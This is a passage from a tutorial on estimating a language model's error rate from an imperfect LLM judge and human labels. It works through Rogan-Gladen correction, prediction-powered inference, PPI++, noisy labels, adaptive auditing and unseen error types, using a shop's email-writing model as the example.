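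Finding no errors in a sample only puts a rough upper limit on the error rate. If a share *p* of passes is faulty, the probability that a sample of *n* contains no faulty email is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. A clean sample of 300 passes therefore still allows an error rate of about 1%, which could mean 900 faulty emails a year if the judge passes 90,000. The staff would have to read about 1,500 passes to have a 95% chance of seeing an error that affects 1 in 500.

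### Applying the audit to a new batch

The next month, the judge flags 13% of a new batch. The staff would like to estimate the error rate without labelling another 300 emails. Let *e* be the true error rate, *f* the share flagged, *s* the sensitivity and *t* the specificity. The flags consist of the faulty emails that the judge catches and the acceptable ones that it wrongly flags:

*f* = *se* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *e*).

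Solving for *e* gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

*e* = (*f* + *t* − 1) / (*s* + *t* − 1).

The denominator is *J*, which also determines how much a model learns from an imperfect checker. For the shop's judge, *J* is 0.428, so the estimate for the new batch is (0.13 + 0.965 − 1)/0.428, or about 22%. Dividing by 0.428 multiplies every change by about 2.3, so a rise of 3 percentage points in the flag rate raises the estimated error rate by 7 points.

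The correction also magnifies any mistake in estimating how many errors the judge misses. If the judge had missed 52 errors in the first batch, the estimate for the new batch would be 18%, and if it had missed 124, the estimate would be 29%. That range doesn't include the uncertainty from the new batch.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction for model judges, with an interval that includes the uncertainty in both the new outputs and the labelled ones. They also show when an uncorrected figure is too high or too low. The uncorrected figure is right only when missed errors and false alarms cancel, which for the shop's judge happens at an error rate of about 6%. The judge reports too few errors above that rate and too many below it. If only 1% of emails were faulty, for example, it would flag about 4%. This may help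 explain why the evaluators that Godbole and Jia tested overestimated the rate of unsupported claims on some datasets and underestimated it on others.

In simulations with 1,000 judged outputs and 200 labelled ones, Lee and colleagues found that intervals based on the raw figure almost never contained the true value. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time, as intended.

The correction assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity have not changed since the audit. This is plausible if the email writer makes more errors of the same kinds in the same proportions. But suppose the extra 30 flags per 1,000 emails are all for emails without an order number, which the judge always catches. Then 151 + 30 = 181 emails are faulty, or 18.1%. The corrected figure of 22% is too high because the new mix of errors has raised the judge's sensitivity to 55%. *Robust LLM Evaluation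 with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) partly addresses this with a version of the calculation that lets the judge's error rates differ between kinds of output.

### The judge's average plus a correction

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need the judge's sensitivity or specificity. It takes the judge's average over all the outputs and adds the average difference between the human label and the judge's verdict on the labelled ones:

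estimate = judge's average + average of (human label − judge's verdict),

where 1 stands for faulty and 0 for acceptable. In the first batch, the judge's average is 10%. Each of the 30 false alarms contributes −1 to the correction, and each of the 18 missed errors contributes +1, counted 4.5 times. The correction is (81 − 30)/1,000, or 5.1 percentage points, which gives 15.1% again.

Without the weights, the correction would be (18 − 30)/300, or −4 points, and the estimate would fall to 6%. The basic formula assumes that the labelled outputs are a random sample of all outputs, so a team that labels all its flags has to adjust for that.

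Both methods give 15.1% for the batch that supplied the labels, but they give different rates for the new batch. The table includes a third method, which assumes that 70% of flagged emails and 9% of passed emails are faulty, as in the labelled batch.

| What has to stay the same | Estimate for the new batch |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity (Rogan-Gladen) | 22.1% |
| Average difference between labels and verdicts (prediction-powered inference) | 18.1% |
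| Shares of flags and passes that are faulty | 16.9% |

Lee and colleagues make this comparison in general terms. If only the true error rate changes, the first method stays right and the other two are biased. In the example with the missing order numbers, however, the second is exactly right. The shop can't tell from the flag rate which of these has happened, and the reliable way to find out is to label some emails from the new batch.

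With new labels, prediction-powered inference is usually the better method. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that its variance is lower than that of the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. They also examine a refinement, PPI++, which starts from the human labels alone and uses the judge only as far as it helps:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on all outputs − judge's average on the labelled ones).

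Suppose the staff label a random sample and reject 17% of it. The judge flagged 12% of that sample but only 10% of the whole batch, so the sample probably has more than its share of faulty emails. With λ = 1, which is ordinary prediction-powered inference, the estimate falls to 15%. With λ = 0, the judge has no influence and the estimate stays at 17%. PPI++ uses the value of λ that minimises the estimate's variance.

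According to the formulas in that paper, the shop would need about 254 human labels with prediction-powered inference, or 222 with PPI++, to match the precision of 300 randomly chosen ones, provided the judge had read a very large number of emails. With Rogan-Gladen it would need about 850. A judge with a sensitivity of 46% therefore reduces the number of labels needed modestly at best, and increases it if the shop uses Rogan-Gladen.

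*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) argues for accepting that judges are biased and correcting the result, whereas most earlier work tried to build better judges. It extends prediction-powered inference to search results, where people label individual documents but the score is calculated for the whole query. The two approaches can be combined, since a better judge reduces the number of labels needed for the correction.

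### Comparing two models with one correction

The shop may want to know which of two language models writes better emails. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that auditing the judge once and using the same sensitivity and specificity for both models, though convenient, can make the comparison badly wrong.

The study compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. On biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead according to two judges, with a 95% interval for each.

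| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

The worse model scored higher on the raw verdicts. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made the mistake larger, and the interval for the difference still excluded zero. This happened because the judges were much better at assessing one model's answers than the other's. With Mistral Large as the judge, *J* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but made the intervals too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly identified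 the better model but overestimated its lead.

In mathematics, the true difference between the two models was only 0.3 points, and the difference between their values of *J* could have been chance. Even so, the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. So finding no clear difference in *J* doesn't make it safe to share a correction, particularly when the models are close.

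Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and *J* with intervals for every model compared, and stating whether the models shared a set of labels. When *J* is low or differs between models, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than picking the formula that gives the most favourable result. The study covers a few subjects and two fairly small models, so it shows that the reversal can happen, but not how often.

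### Whether the judge saves any labels

All of these corrections need human labels, so the shop could also skip the judge and estimate the error rate from a random sample labelled by people. Lee and colleagues compared the two options on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous responses. They used the Rogan-Gladen correction and assumed an unlimited supply of judged responses. None of the seven judges gave a more precise estimate than the human labels alone, though the strongest, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came close. On AlpacaEval, which is easier for judges, even the small GPT-4.1-mini gave a more precise estimate than the human labels alone.

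Choi and colleagues made a similar comparison on 8,000 MMLU-Pro questions, with eight models judging one another's answers. They calculated how many human labels a direct audit would need for each label needed to calibrate the judge, so a ratio above 1 means the judge saves labels. The ratio exceeded 1 for only 6 of the 56 pairings, and for none on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with images. These ratios are optimistic because they were calculated as if auditors could pick the ideal mix of correct and incorrect answers to label before knowing which are which.

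High accuracy was a poor guide to the ratio. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly but had a ratio of only 0.25. GPT-5.5 had answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate. When GPT-5.5 judged the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, it was right 89% of the time and had the highest ratio, 1.45. The shop's judge, with 88.9% agreement, would have a ratio of 0.44.

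Including the cost of running the judge reduced the savings further. The judge saved money only when a human label cost more than about 9 cents in the best of the six pairings, and more than $21 in the worst.

Both comparisons use Rogan-Gladen and consider a single estimate. A shop with a new batch every week could reuse one audit for many batches if the judge's error rates held steady, and PPI++ makes better use of a mediocre judge than Rogan-Gladen does. The judge's flags also let staff fix emails before they go out, so catching the 70 errors would be worthwhile even if the judge didn't help estimate the error rate.

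### Labels that contain errors

The calculations so far treat the staff's labels as correct. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) tested how well two human annotators could decide whether two database entries describe the same thing, using pairs for which the right answer was known. The annotators recognised every matching pair but only 82.7% of those that did not match. The figures are rough because there were only about 50 pairs of each kind, but every error was to call a non-matching pair a match. The judges in that study had kappas of 0.743 to 0.871 against the annotators, and a judge that repeats the annotators' mistakes gets a higher kappa.

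If the labellers' own error rates are known, the shop can apply the same correction a second time. Choi and colleagues derive this version. Suppose the staff recognise 90% of faulty emails and wrongly reject 2% of acceptable ones. The 15.1% is then the staff's rejection rate, and the true error rate is (0.151 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or 14.9%. The error rate barely changes because the staff's two kinds of mistake almost cancel, but the judge's sensitivity rises from 46% to 52% when the shop makes the same correction separately for flags and passes.

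That calculation assumes that the staff are equally reliable on the emails the judge flagged and those it passed. They may be less reliable on the passed emails, since the errors the judge misses are probably subtler. If the staff recognised every error in the flagged emails but only half of those in the passed emails, the same labels would mean that the judge had missed 162 errors, the true error rate was 23.2% and the judge's sensitivity was 30%.

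If the shop doesn't know how reliably its staff label emails, and each email has only one label, the data don't determine the true error rate. To measure the staff's reliability, the shop needs a set of emails whose correct labels it has established more carefully, for example by having several people discuss each one. The number of these emails limits how precisely the shop can estimate the error rate, however many ordinary labels it adds.

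Repeated labels offer another way to estimate the true error rate. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) builds on Dawid and Skene's 1979 method to model panels of judges. That method uses the pattern of agreement among several annotators to estimate the correct labels and each annotator's error rates together. It gives less weight to an annotator who often disagrees with the others. The basic version assumes that annotators make mistakes independently once the true label is fixed. If three annotators learned the same wrong rule from the same manager, the method will treat their agreement as evidence that the rule is right.

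### Choosing what to label as results arrive

The staff divided their 300 labels reasonably well, but a different split would have estimated the error rate more precisely. The best split gives each group labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its labels, which for the shop means about 45 flags and 255 passes. The staff could not have known this split in advance, because it depends on the error rates they were trying to find.

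One answer is the two-stage design that Choi and colleagues describe. People first label about 10 outputs from each group, then use the results to decide where the remaining labels should go. Averaging all the labels in a group afterwards would give an error rate that is too low over many audits. If the first 10 happen to contain no errors, the group gets few further labels and the lucky result counts heavily, whereas if they contain several, the group gets many more labels, which dilute the unlucky result. Choi and colleagues avoid this bias by using the second sample only to estimate the error rate among the outputs that the first did not include.

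A poor allocation of labels can make the estimate much less accurate. The same paper simulated audits of GPT-5.5 that grouped answers by the model's stated confidence, and most answers fell into the high-confidence groups. With 200 labels split equally among the groups, the typical error in the estimate was 4.56 percentage points. With labels split in proportion to group size, it was 2.46, close to the 2.41 of an ideal allocation.

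In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) decide separately for each output, as it arrives, whether a person will read it. A model trained on the earlier labels predicts how likely the output is to be faulty and how uncertain that prediction is. The more uncertain the prediction, the higher the probability that a person reads the output, and this probability never falls below a fixed minimum.

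Unequal probabilities would distort a plain average, so each output that someone reads gets more weight the less likely it was to be chosen. If *m* is the prediction, π the probability of being read and *y* the human label, the output contributes *m* when nobody reads it and

*m* + (*y* − *m*)/π

when somebody does. Take an email with a predicted 10% chance of being faulty and a 20% chance of being read. It contributes 0.1 if unread, 4.6 if read and faulty, and −0.4 if read and acceptable. If the email is faulty, the average contribution is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 4.6 = 1, and if it is acceptable, the average is 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0. The estimate is therefore right on average even when the predictions are bad. Bad predictions only make it noisier.

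The minimum probability allows the method to find a specification gap. A model trained without examples of emails with wrong return addresses will predict with confidence that such emails are fine, so people who read only the uncertain cases would never see one.

The method also lets the staff stop labelling whenever they like. An ordinary 95% interval is valid for a sample size fixed in advance. Someone who recalculates it after every label and stops as soon as the result looks good will be wrong more than 5% of the time. Gao and colleagues construct a sequence of intervals instead. With at least 95% probability, every interval in the sequence contains the true value. On Chatbot Arena, their method needed about 870 labels to reach an interval 10 percentage points wide, while the best competing method needed about 1,100. The guarantee assumes that the source of the outputs doesn't change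 and that the human labels are correct.

Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2026) use selective labelling for a different purpose in *AURA*. They predict which of a judge's verdicts people would agree with and send the uncertain ones for review. They warn that this procedure can preserve and amplify the judge's bias if the initial trusted verdicts come from that same judge.

### Errors that no formula repairs

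Suppose the email writer starts giving the address of a warehouse that has closed. None of the 300 labelled emails had this error. In the next batch, 50 otherwise acceptable emails contain it, and the judge passes them all. The flag rate is still 10%, so every method that relies on the old labels still gives an estimate of 15.1%, while the true error rate is 20.1%. The interval doesn't widen, because it accounts for chance variation in the sample but not for changes in what the email writer produces. Such changes are especially likely if the shop trains the email writer on the judge's verdicts.

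New labels can reveal this error. If the staff read 60 random passes from the new batch, there is about a 97% chance that at least one will have the wrong address. Sixty emails are far too few to estimate the error rate precisely, but enough to show that the old audit no longer applies. A small random sample from every batch is therefore a sensible supplement to a large annual audit.

More labels don't help if the staff can't recognise the error. Suppose the staff, like the judge with the August policy, don't know that the refund period is now 21 days. They will all accept emails that promise 30. The estimated number of these errors will be zero, and each further label will shrink the interval towards zero. The company may not discover the error until a customer complains that the warehouse refused a return on day 25.
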